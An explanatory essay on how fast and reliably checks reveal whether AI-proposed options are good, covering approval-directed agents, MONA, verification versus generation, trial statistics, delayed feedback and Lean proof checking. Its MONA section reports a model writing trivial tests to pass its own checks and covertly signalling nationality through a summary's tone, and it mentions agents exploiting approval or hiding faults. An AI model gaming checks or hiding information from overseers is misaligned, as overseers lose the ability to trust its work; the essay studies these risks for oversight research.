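# How quickly and reliably different fields reveal whether a new option is good

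## Approving an option the overseer could not have found

Fields differ in how quickly and reliably they show whether a new idea is good. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but a primary school reform may take fifteen years to show its effect. By then curricula, family incomes and the job market have changed too, so the effect of the reform itself is hard to isolate. Investors, regulators and research funders have always had to deal with this difference. AI systems make it more pressing because they can search far more possibilities than a person can and propose something no person would have thought of.

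The *overseer* is the person or group that decides whether to approve an *option*, which is anything the AI system puts forward, such as a proof, a program, a drug, a policy or a plan. A *check* is any procedure that returns evidence on whether an option is good. The *outcome* is what the option eventually brings about, which may differ from what the check measured. A brilliant option and a terrible one can look equally strange to the overseer. This matters for most plans, but hardly matters for proofs, which an overseer can approve without much understanding. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes mathematicians who believe a 166-page AI-written proof about fluid flow is correct but have so far learned very little from it.

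### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano proposes an AI agent, Arthur, that chooses actions by predicting how a human overseer, Hugh, would rate them. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead pick the action with the best expected outcome, whether or not Hugh could see why it was best. In chess, Arthur would play the move Hugh would think strongest, even if a goal-directed program could find a stronger one.

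Christiano acknowledges that decisions made this way can be no better than the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. Arthur is still useful to Hugh, mostly because Arthur predicts the ratings of a hypothetical Hugh who is better placed to judge than the real one. The hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on each decision, use assistants and powerful computers, and judge much smaller steps, such as which line of chess moves to explore next. He can also have the benefit of hindsight. *Approval-directed bootstrapping* adds a series of agents, in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time oversees a slightly smarter one, which then oversees one smarter still.

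All of this widens the range of options that Hugh can recognise as good, but it still excludes any good option that he would misjudge even at his imagined best. An approval-directed agent can therefore improve on its overseer's own ideas only where the overseer recognises a good option on sight or has a check that reveals it. Hindsight differs from the other items on the list. If Arthur must predict what Hugh would say after seeing the outcome, Arthur has to make the hard forecast instead of Hugh, and nobody can check it until the outcome arrives.

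The rating scale also needs care. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under a car, and thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate excessive caution only slightly below the best action. If he rates waiting at 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, and a collapse at 0, Arthur waits.

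In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a method for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA credits it with the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its code did well on those but badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

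A second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, it learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. The signalling returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the outcome. For the method to work, approval has to depend on whether a step looks good before its results are known.

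That requirement protects the overseer, but it can also rule out good options that the overseer doesn't recognize. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and looked like a blunder until after the game. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method, MONA, would struggle to produce such a move because no human would have approved it. They do not recommend MONA for current systems. Their experiments were also small, with two steps for the language models and a toy grid for longer sequences. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback.

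### Is checking easier than finding?

The approval idea works to the extent that recognising a good option is easier than coming up with one. AI researchers call these tasks *verifying* and *generating*, and have argued for years about whether verifying is generally easier. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues that it is in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could never build. He also points to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

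The conference figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Leike himself gives exceptions in which producing something is easier than judging it. Anyone can write their own signature, but judging whether a signature is genuine takes skill, and encrypting a picture of a dog is far easier than telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

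His formal evidence comes from computer science, and sudoku illustrates it. The player must fill a grid so that no row, column or box repeats a number. A computer solves the ordinary 9-by-9 puzzle within a second, according to IEEE Spectrum, but solving becomes hard as the grid grows. To check a completed grid of *n*² by *n*² cells, a computer reads each cell three times, once each for its row, column and box. That makes 3*n*⁴ readings, or 243 for the ordinary puzzle and 30,000 for a 100-by-100 one. For solving, as SciLogs' *On Trial* explains, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every combination, and the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with *n*.

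Sudoku of any size belongs to a class of problems called *NP*. A yes-or-no question ("does this grid have a solution?") is in NP if every yes has evidence, here the filled-in grid, that a computer can check in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class *P* contains the questions a computer can answer from scratch within such a limit. Everything in P is also in NP, because finding a solution is one way of verifying it, as Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin asked in 1971 whether the two classes are the same, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP*. Most computer scientists think they differ, but nobody has proved it, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still called the question unsolved in late November.

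### The objection from selection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this evidence comes from a biased sample. By definition, NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, but an overseer can't infer from this whether the same is true of problems outside NP.

He supports this with a case that goes the other way. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no procedure can decide whether any given program halts. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a new program that takes any program's text and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text. The new program then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When given its own text, the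 new program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, so the procedure cannot exist. An overseer who runs a program learns that it halts if it stops, but a program still running after a week might stop later or never.

The comparison is a bit lopsided, since it sets making one easy example against judging every possible one, but the overseer is in roughly that position. Someone writing a program can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to judge whatever program they are given.

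The overseer doesn't have to rule on every program. A program with no loops or repeated calls obviously halts, and the overseer can send back any program that is harder to judge and ask for a clearer version or a proof that it halts. The proposer then has to supply both an option and a reason the overseer can follow. I think competent reviewers already work this way for much delegated work.

The reply has two weaknesses. Sending back everything unclear rejects good options whose merit is hard to see, and it would have rejected Move 37. It also doesn't catch a program that looks fine but hides a fault, and a proposer under pressure to win approval may drift towards such programs. A second AI system could help by looking for faults, because a claimed security hole is usually easy to confirm by carrying out the attack. But confirming and repairing some holes does not establish that none remains,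 and the overseer's approval depends on the code being safe for every possible input.

Wentworth's other rejoinder is that people may not think to check for some flaws. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that close research into almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would turn up flaws that make his life worse and that he didn't notice when buying it. A buyer can test in a minute whether a chair holds them, but it is harder to tell in the shop whether a month of desk work in it will give them a sore neck. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice, and AI systems could likewise leave such flaws in their work if overseers approve it based only on its visible properties.

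The discussion under the post includes the argument that choosing the best refrigerator for a person's long-term values is not in NP, because nobody can write down a test for the right choice. One commenter replies that this isn't a formal computational problem, so complexity classes tell us little about it. That seems correct, and it weakens both sides' use of NP. Faster computers would not help this shopper, because the shopper has no definition of "best".

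Another commenter objects that Wentworth has changed the claim. "Verifying is easier than generating" can hold even if verifying is hard, and spotting a refrigerator's flaws is surely less work than building a better refrigerator. That is fair, but the two claims matter for different decisions. Whether to delegate a job depends largely on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the job, while an overseer deciding whether to approve the result needs to know if the check is good enough. A check can take a hundredth of the work and still miss the flaw that matters. How much this should worry an overseer depends on the stakes. A few missed flaws in a refrigerator are tolerable, but Wentworth argues that with a dangerous AI system, one hard-to-check property that is necessary for survival is enough to block safe delegation.

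Neither slogan is true in general. Whether work is easier to check than to do varies even within a single job, as a programmer in the same discussion describes. Reviewing a colleague's finished feature is much quicker than building it. Judging whether it was the right feature requires knowing the whole project, and seeing whether it succeeded takes a few months of use. Whether the company is heading in the right direction may stay unclear well after that. It is therefore more useful to ask how hard it is to check a particular property, in a particular field, with a particular method.

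### Inspection, trial and forecast

An overseer can check an option in three ways. *Inspection* means examining the option itself, as when a mathematician reads a proof or an engineer reads code. *Trial* means using the option, fully or on a small scale, and observing what happens. *Forecasting* means predicting its consequences from theory, past cases or judgement. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson made a related distinction for shoppers. A buyer can judge a "search quality", such as the style of a dress, by looking before paying, but can't judge an "experience quality" beforehand. For some goods even experience isn't enough. A car owner, for example, may never learn whether an expensive repair was necessary.

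In everyday life, people are often confident they can check an option because they can try it, but they can't always do that. Leike gives the example of code that might contain a trojan, a hidden harmful function. Running the code could cause the harm, so the overseer has to inspect it first. Leike concedes that rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

Trying an option can also be a slow or unreliable way to learn whether it is good. *Delay* is the time between acting on an option and seeing its outcome. *Noise* is random variation in results that averages out over many trials. *Confounding* occurs when other causes vary with the option, so that observers mistake their effects for the option's. It is worse than noise because more data of the same kind does not remove the error. In a *one-off decision*, someone chooses once, in circumstances that won't recur,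 and never observes the alternative. A comment on Wentworth's post gives a similar example, in which a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that launches once and fails. The worker who built the backup connector still can't tell whether that part was sound.

Where trying an option is slow or impossible, the overseer relies on forecasts, often with the help of a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters. For example, a doctor may use a tumour's shrinkage in place of years of life. A check can mislead the overseer if it has poor *coverage*, meaning that it measures too little of what the overseer cares about. A test suite may measure speed and correctness but not security.

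Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts research by how it can be checked. Some work aims to improve a clear number. Ordinary science is harder to measure, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting it, and he thinks people have judged it fairly well. In philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people reach views by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. He thinks people have judged work in these fields much less well. He also notes that an evaluator can examine the process that produced an output as well as the output itself. People trust a colleague's unfamiliar result partly because they know how the colleague works, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

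AI developers are particularly interested in work that can be scored with a clear number, because it supplies a *verifiable reward*, a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches or a test passes. In a *quick-check field*, such checks, or others nearly as fast and dependable, cover most of what matters. In a *slow-outcome field*, the decisive evidence comes late, is mixed with the effects of other causes, or never comes. Most fields lie somewhere in between or contain both kinds of question. A chemist can measure a new drug's purity in an afternoon, but finding out whether the drug lengthens lives may take a decade.

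## What makes a check quick and reliable

Six properties determine how much an overseer can learn from a check: speed, cost per trial, noise, confounding, repeatability and coverage. They vary separately, so a field can do well on one and badly on another. In chemistry, for example, a purity test is fast and repeatable, but purity is only a small part of what a patient cares about. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses a similar list of five properties to judge which tasks suit AI training.

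### The six properties

A forester comparing two kinds of oak faces a *delay* of decades, but can plant both kinds at random over one hillside so that soil and weather affect them alike, which leaves almost no *confounding*. A shopkeeper who changes the window display can see the next day whether sales changed, but something else, such as a street festival that brought in customers, may have caused the change.

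*Cost per trial* is whatever the overseer spends or risks each time the check runs. A crash test takes less than a second but destroys a car. *Noise* matters more when the overseer is looking for a smaller effect. A fertiliser that doubles the harvest stands out in a single field, but a 2% gain is lost among the ordinary differences between fields. Noise and delay also limit how reliable experts' intuition can become.

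*Repeatability* is whether the overseer can run the check again in the same conditions. Even an inexpensive check may not be repeatable. A firm can interview two finalists for little money, but it hires only one and never sees how the other would have done. Repeatability is especially important when harms are rare. According to Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, if nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 20 operations without a complication, the complication rate could therefore still be 15%. A one-off decision provides only one trial, while ruling out a rate of harm above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without harm.

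A spelling checker does very well on the first five properties: it is instant, free, noiseless, unconfounded and endlessly repeatable. But its *coverage* is poor, since a correctly spelled letter can still offend its recipient. Poor coverage is easy to overlook because nothing in the results looks wrong.

### How long one verdict takes

Suppose the overseer gives a new treatment to one group and the old treatment to another. Let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread, and δ the difference between the group averages that the overseer wants to be able to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offers a rule that he thinks statisticians should memorise. Each group needs about

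*n* = 16σ²/δ²

people. A trial of this size has 80% power, meaning that it detects a true difference of δ four times in five. It also has 5% significance, meaning that if the treatments don't differ at all, it reports a difference one time in twenty.

The 16 comes from a short calculation. The gap between two group averages has a standard error, or typical random error, of σ√(2/*n*). An observed gap is significant at 5% if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true gap of δ to produce a significant result 80% of the time, δ must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ², which Lehr rounds up. The rule is rough for tiny groups (with six people in each, the power is really 72%), and stricter standards require larger groups. For 95% power at 1% significance, the 16 becomes 36.

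Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In Columbia University's example, a study looking for a 10-point difference in IQ, with a standard deviation of 20, needs 64 people per group, and one looking for a 5-point difference would need 256. More precise measurement helps by reducing the standard deviation, and halving it cuts the required sample to a quarter.

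The time to one verdict is then

*T* = 2*n*/*r* + *L*,

where *r* is the number of people who enrol per month, 2*n* is the total in both groups and *L* is the delay between enrolling a person and seeing the outcome. Some invented figures show how far apart fields can be. A programmer whose tests take ten minutes can get about 525,600 verdicts one after another in ten years. Now take a drug whose effect is 0.1σ. Each group needs 1,600 patients, or 3,200 in all. If 100 enrol each month and each needs two years of follow-up, the verdict takes 32 + 24 = 56 months. Ten years has room for two full rounds.

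The two terms in *T* sometimes depend on each other. Another rule, from Columbia University, is that detecting a halving of a rare risk takes about 50 cases in the comparison group. If 8% of untreated patients have a heart attack within five years, the trial needs 625 patients per group, or 1,250 in all. At 100 patients a month, enrolment and follow-up take about 73 months. Halving the follow-up halves the number of heart attacks per patient, so the trial needs twice as many patients, but it finishes in 55 months. Cutting follow-up to one year raises the number of patients to 6,250 and the total time to about 75 months. These figures assume that heart attacks occur at a steady rate and that the drug works at once. Researchers can also shorten *L* by using a surrogate outcome, but this may reduce coverage.

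Some fields cannot add more subjects. If 25 American states adopt a law and 25 do not, the same rule, solved for the difference, gives a detectable difference of 4σ/√*n*, or 0.8σ, where *n* is the number of states in each group and σ is now the spread between states. If states follow a bell curve, a change of that size would lift a state from the middle to about eleventh out of fifty. A law with a smaller effect could still be worth having, but this comparison would probably miss it. Adding a million residents to each state would not help much, because the law varies by state.

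### Errors that more data cannot remove

So far the only errors have been random ones. Suppose that confounding also shifts the measured difference by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because healthier patients tend to choose the new treatment. The estimate is then the true effect, plus *b*, plus a random error that averages zero. Squaring the total error and taking its average gives

expected squared error = *b*² + 2σ²/*n*.

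The second term is the square of the standard error, and it shrinks towards zero as the groups grow. The first term does not contain *n*, so more data cannot bring the error below *b*². If the overseer knew *b*, they could subtract it, but usually they know neither its size nor its direction.

A comparison with a hypothetical bias of 0.1σ has an expected squared error of at least 0.01σ², even if it uses the records of every patient in the country. A trial that assigns treatments at random avoids this bias and reaches an expected squared error of 0.01σ² with 200 patients per group.

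A larger sample protects an overseer against noise, but it also makes a biased comparison more likely to mislead. Suppose the treatment does nothing and the bias of 0.1σ favours it. The comparison then reports a significant benefit about 29% of the time with 400 patients per group, about 80% of the time with 1,600, and almost always with 6,400. The narrow margin of error in a large sample would also make the false result look reassuring.

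Poor coverage has a similar effect. If a check leaves out a side effect, *b* is the harm from that side effect, and the overseer can't reduce it by measuring everything else more precisely.

### What a pass means for an unfamiliar option

An overseer who can't judge an option by looking at it has to rely on the check and on how often such options turn out to be good. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of an AI system's proposals are good, and that a check passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 95 of the 100 good ones pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 95 of the 590 proposals that pass, or about 16%, are good.

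If the check passes just 0.01% of bad proposals, about one bad proposal gets through along with the 95 good ones, so a proposal that passes has a 99% chance of being good. When good options are rare, the reliability of a pass depends mostly on how few of the bad ones the check lets through. A formal proof checker can plausibly reach a rate as low as 0.01% for the claim that a proof is valid. The drug trial above can't, because 2.5% of useless drugs show a significant benefit by luck (the other half of the 5% show significant harm). It also misses a fifth of the good drugs. If 1% of the drugs are good and the rest do nothing, a drug that passes after 56 months has about a 24% chance of being good.

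Repeating the check can remedy this if its errors are independent. With the 95% and 5% check, a second pass would then raise the 16% to 78%, and a third would raise it to nearly 99%. But if three test suites all ignore security, their errors are not independent, and the same insecure program can pass all three.

The 1% share of good proposals is also a guess. If half the proposals are good, one that passes a single check has a 95% chance of being good. An overseer with a long record of an AI system's earlier proposals can estimate the share, but only in fields where the outcomes of those proposals are known. The 5% pass rate for bad proposals is no more certain, because it was measured on ordinary bad proposals. A system that has learned what passes may produce bad proposals that get through far more often.

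Where a good check is expensive, the overseer can first screen the candidates with a cheap one. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much this can help. The overseer screens *K* candidates and fully checks only the *B* that look most promising. Checking at random would find a good candidate with probability *p*, the share of good ones. After screening, that probability is at most

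*p* + √(0.35 × *J* × *K*/*B*),

where *J* is the amount of information, in bits, that the screen gives about whether a candidate is worth checking. Suppose *p* is 1%, the overseer screens 100 candidates for each one they check, and the screen is very weak, with *J* at one ten-thousandth of a bit. The ceiling is then about 7%.

Few screens will get near that ceiling. Lei You shows that the benefit depends on whether the screen occasionally gives exceptionally high scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula for what a screen achieves gives about 1.3% in the same example, and screening 10,000 candidates per check instead of 100 raises the benefit by less than half. An AI system that produces many proposals therefore helps an overseer less than it seems, unless a few of them score much higher than the rest for good reason. The analysis doesn't cover proposers who tailor their work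 to the screen.

### Deciding while results are outstanding

Overseers often have to keep making decisions while they wait for results. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies how this delay affects a learner who makes *n* decisions in a row and sees each result τ decisions later. The learner's *regret* is how much better it would have done in total by making the best single choice every time. Suppose that without delay the regret is at most *f*(*n*).

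In the random setting, each option's results are independent draws from odds that never change. Delay then adds at most an amount proportional to τ, so the regret is about *f*(*n*) + τ. The added regret comes from the poor choices the learner makes before the first results arrive. A late result is as informative as a prompt one because the odds have not changed. Joulani and colleagues keep a queue of results for each option and feed them to an ordinary learning method as if they had just come in.

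In the adversarial setting, the results can change in any way, as if an opponent chose them. The bound becomes (τ + 1) × *f*(*n*/(τ + 1)). The learner achieves it by running τ + 1 copies of an ordinary method in rotation. Each copy has received its last result by its next turn, so it works as if there were no delay, but it learns from only one in every τ + 1 decisions. Since *f* typically grows like the square root of *n*, delay multiplies the regret by about √(τ + 1).

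In an invented example with 10,000 decisions, a delay of 99 and *f*(*n*) = √*n*, regret without delay is at most 100. Delay raises this limit to about 200 in the random setting and 1,000 in the adversarial one. The adversarial limit is a worst case, and an economy is not an opponent, but that limit is still the more relevant one wherever conditions may have changed by the time a result arrives. A drug tested on stable human biology is closer to the random setting.

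Joulani and colleagues believed the contrast was right but could prove it unavoidable only for a learner that also sees what its unchosen options would have produced, which overseers seldom see. In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016), Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues found that the adversarial penalty is smaller for a learner that sees only the results of its own choices. With *K* options, a delay of *d* and *T* decisions, the lowest achievable regret grows like √((*K* + *d*)*T*), ignoring logarithms, while the method of separate copies gives √((*d* + 1)*KT*). A delay of 99 still multiplies the lowest achievable regret by about seven when there are two options, but by only 1.4 when there are a hundred, because a learner with that many options already learns slowly.

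The main contrast holds in later work. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of roughly √(*T* + total delay) for convex problems, in which a compromise between two choices never does worse than the average of the two. This is again 1,000 in the example. For the random setting, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) gives an added term about equal to the average delay, however many options there are.

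Learning is harder when the delay depends on the result itself. For example, a company takes longer to confirm a large sale than a click, so the first results it sees are not typical. If the learner also uses what it knows about one option to estimate others with shared features, the penalty for delay grows with the square root of the number of features. An overseer who judges a new option by its similarity to old ones faces much the same problem.

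These results all measure delay as the number of decisions made before an outcome arrives, rather than in days. The drug trial that enrols 100 patients a month has treated 2,400 before the first two-year outcome comes in. A ministry that makes one reform every five years, and sees its effect after two, knows the result of each reform before it decides on the next. Its delay by this measure is zero, but it learns from only two reforms in a decade.

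### What parallel trials can and cannot buy

The natural response to slow results is to run trials side by side, which raises *r* in the formula for *T* but doesn't change *L*, the two years of follow-up. If the drug trial enrols 1,000 patients a month instead of 100, the verdict takes 27 months instead of 56. Ten years then has room for four rounds of trials, and unlimited money and patients would only raise that to five. Parallel trials can also share a comparison group. Testing ten drugs takes twenty groups of patients if each drug has its own comparison group, but eleven if they all share one.

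If the overseer only has to choose between existing options, a few rounds are nearly enough. Clinical researchers treat patients in batches and learn only between batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) points out that waiting for each patient's result before treating the next is impractical. In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) calculated the regret, meaning the total benefit lost by not always giving the better treatment, when there are two treatments. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 464 with two batches, 193 with three and 136 with four. It would be 100 if doctors knew every result before treating the next patient.

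When each attempt to invent a better option builds on the last result, the number of rounds of testing matters as well as the number of trials. Suppose a lock has five dials of ten digits each, and each trial shows how many dials, counting from the left, are correct before the first wrong one. If results arrive only at the end of each round, five rounds of ten trials are enough to find the code, one dial per round. With only two rounds, finding it takes 1,100 trials, because the first round has to test every setting of three dials and the second every setting of the other two. With a single round, it takes up to 100,000. More trials can make up for fewer rounds, but the number required grows very quickly. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) proves a related limit for tasks such as finding the best of several options, where any method that keeps the number of trials low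 needs a minimum number of batches.

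## Proofs, games and software tests

Proofs, games and software tests are among the fastest checks, and an overseer can repeat most of them at will. Noise and confounding cause relatively little trouble. The remaining errors come mostly from poor coverage.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even integers is even, someone first writes a *formal statement*: for all integers *m* and *n*, if *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even. They also need an exact definition of "even", which they can take from Mathlib, Lean's main library. There, an integer is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some integer *r*.

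They then write the proof, usually as a list of short commands, such as one that simplifies an equation. Lean expands these into a *proof term*, which spells out every step. Here, the term takes the integers *r* and *s* for which *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s*. To show that *m* + *n* is even, it supplies the integer *r* + *s* and a derivation of *m* + *n* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*).

Finally, a small program called the *kernel* checks the proof term using a few fixed rules of logic. It accepts the proof if every step follows and the conclusion matches the formal statement. If the proof had supplied *r* + *s* + 1 instead, the kernel would have rejected it. A faulty term won't pass even if the software that builds it is full of bugs or the AI system that wrote the proof was guessing. The overseer mainly has to trust the kernel, and programmers have written independent kernels that can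 recheck its results.

An author can get around the kernel by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by assuming extra axioms, but a single command lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on. For a disproof of a conjecture about distances between points, the list on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, contains only three standard axioms and no "sorry".

### Refereeing the Kepler conjecture

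Mathematicians normally rely on referees to check proofs for mistakes, but this works less well when a proof is very long. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than a grocer's stack of oranges (π/√18, or about 74%). The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

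Hales had meanwhile started a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014 and described the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). A sceptic who trusts the software now has to read only the statement and its definitions. Take any set of non-overlapping balls of radius 1, and let *N*(*r*) be the number whose centres lie within a distance *r* of a fixed point. The formal statement is that, for each such set, there is a constant *c* with

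*N*(*r*) ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

for every *r* of at least 1. The first term is the number of balls that a density of π/√18 would allow. The second allows for balls near the edge, which matter less and less as *r* grows.

The formal check took eleven years because it was slow to prepare, though quick to run. AI has greatly reduced the preparation time. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

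### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement is what anyone meant to prove. Problem 124 on a public list of Erdős's open problems shows how this can go wrong. In November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) told a forum of Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, had proved Problem 124 in Lean by itself. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems needed to confirm first that the formal statement was correct.

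The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and list the powers of each, starting with 1:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The problem is whether every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. It covers any set of different bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, where *d* stands for each base in turn. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

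This version follows easily from a known result. In order, the entries are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Brown's criterion says that if the first entry is 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier ones by more than 1, then every whole number is a sum of entries. For any entry *x* and base *d*, the powers of *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Over all the bases, these sums total at least *x* − 1, so *x* exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1. The harder version, which Erdős seems to have intended, leaves out the 1s. The list then starts at 3, so the criterion doesn't apply.

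Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic ran Aristotle on it. Alexeev believed that his formal statement matched the one on the website, or was even stronger. Lean checked the proof correctly, and the translation into a formal statement may also have been correct, but Erdős had misstated the problem in two of his own papers.

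An AI system that tries many problems tends to find such mistakes because they often make a problem easier. Suppose, for illustration, that mistakes make 5% of the formal statements in a collection easy, and that the system proves 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. About two-thirds of its successes would be proofs of the wrong statement, even though the kernel made no errors.

Misstatements are common even in careful work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that researchers formalised by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind.

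AI systems make these mistakes as well. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system formalised 20 research papers and all its Lean code compiled, but experts judged only 473 of 494 items faithful to the source. Even a 4% error rate adds up when a theorem depends on many definitions. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about Brownian motion that rests on 227 linked items, of which a reviewer needs to read 14 to know what the theorem means. If each of the 14 had a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be about 44%.

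Reading 14 definitions is still far less work than refereeing a long proof, and AI can help. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on 197 formalisations, 110 of which did not match their source. The best model judged 83% correctly, compared with the 56% it would have scored by calling every one a mismatch. It is useful for finding errors but not reliable enough to replace a mathematician.

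### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reported that OpenAI had published ten new results, each with a formal proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

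This time, only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 families, chosen because their problems were prominent, and listed formal proofs of the headline result for 19. These include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to some problems, and of a faster theoretical limit for multiplying matrices. A claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects has no formal version.

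Xie did not run any of the Lean files. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of the projects to study how the proofs are built. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of the proofs in Mathlib. The extra length doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it makes the proof harder for a person to learn from.

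The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof and in one to update a citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Infobae's article of 29 November still gives the number of withdrawals as three.

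Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but the error rate is unknown because mathematicians have not had time to check most of the others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, with some errors that may be serious. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Even an expert may be unable to review some of these. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

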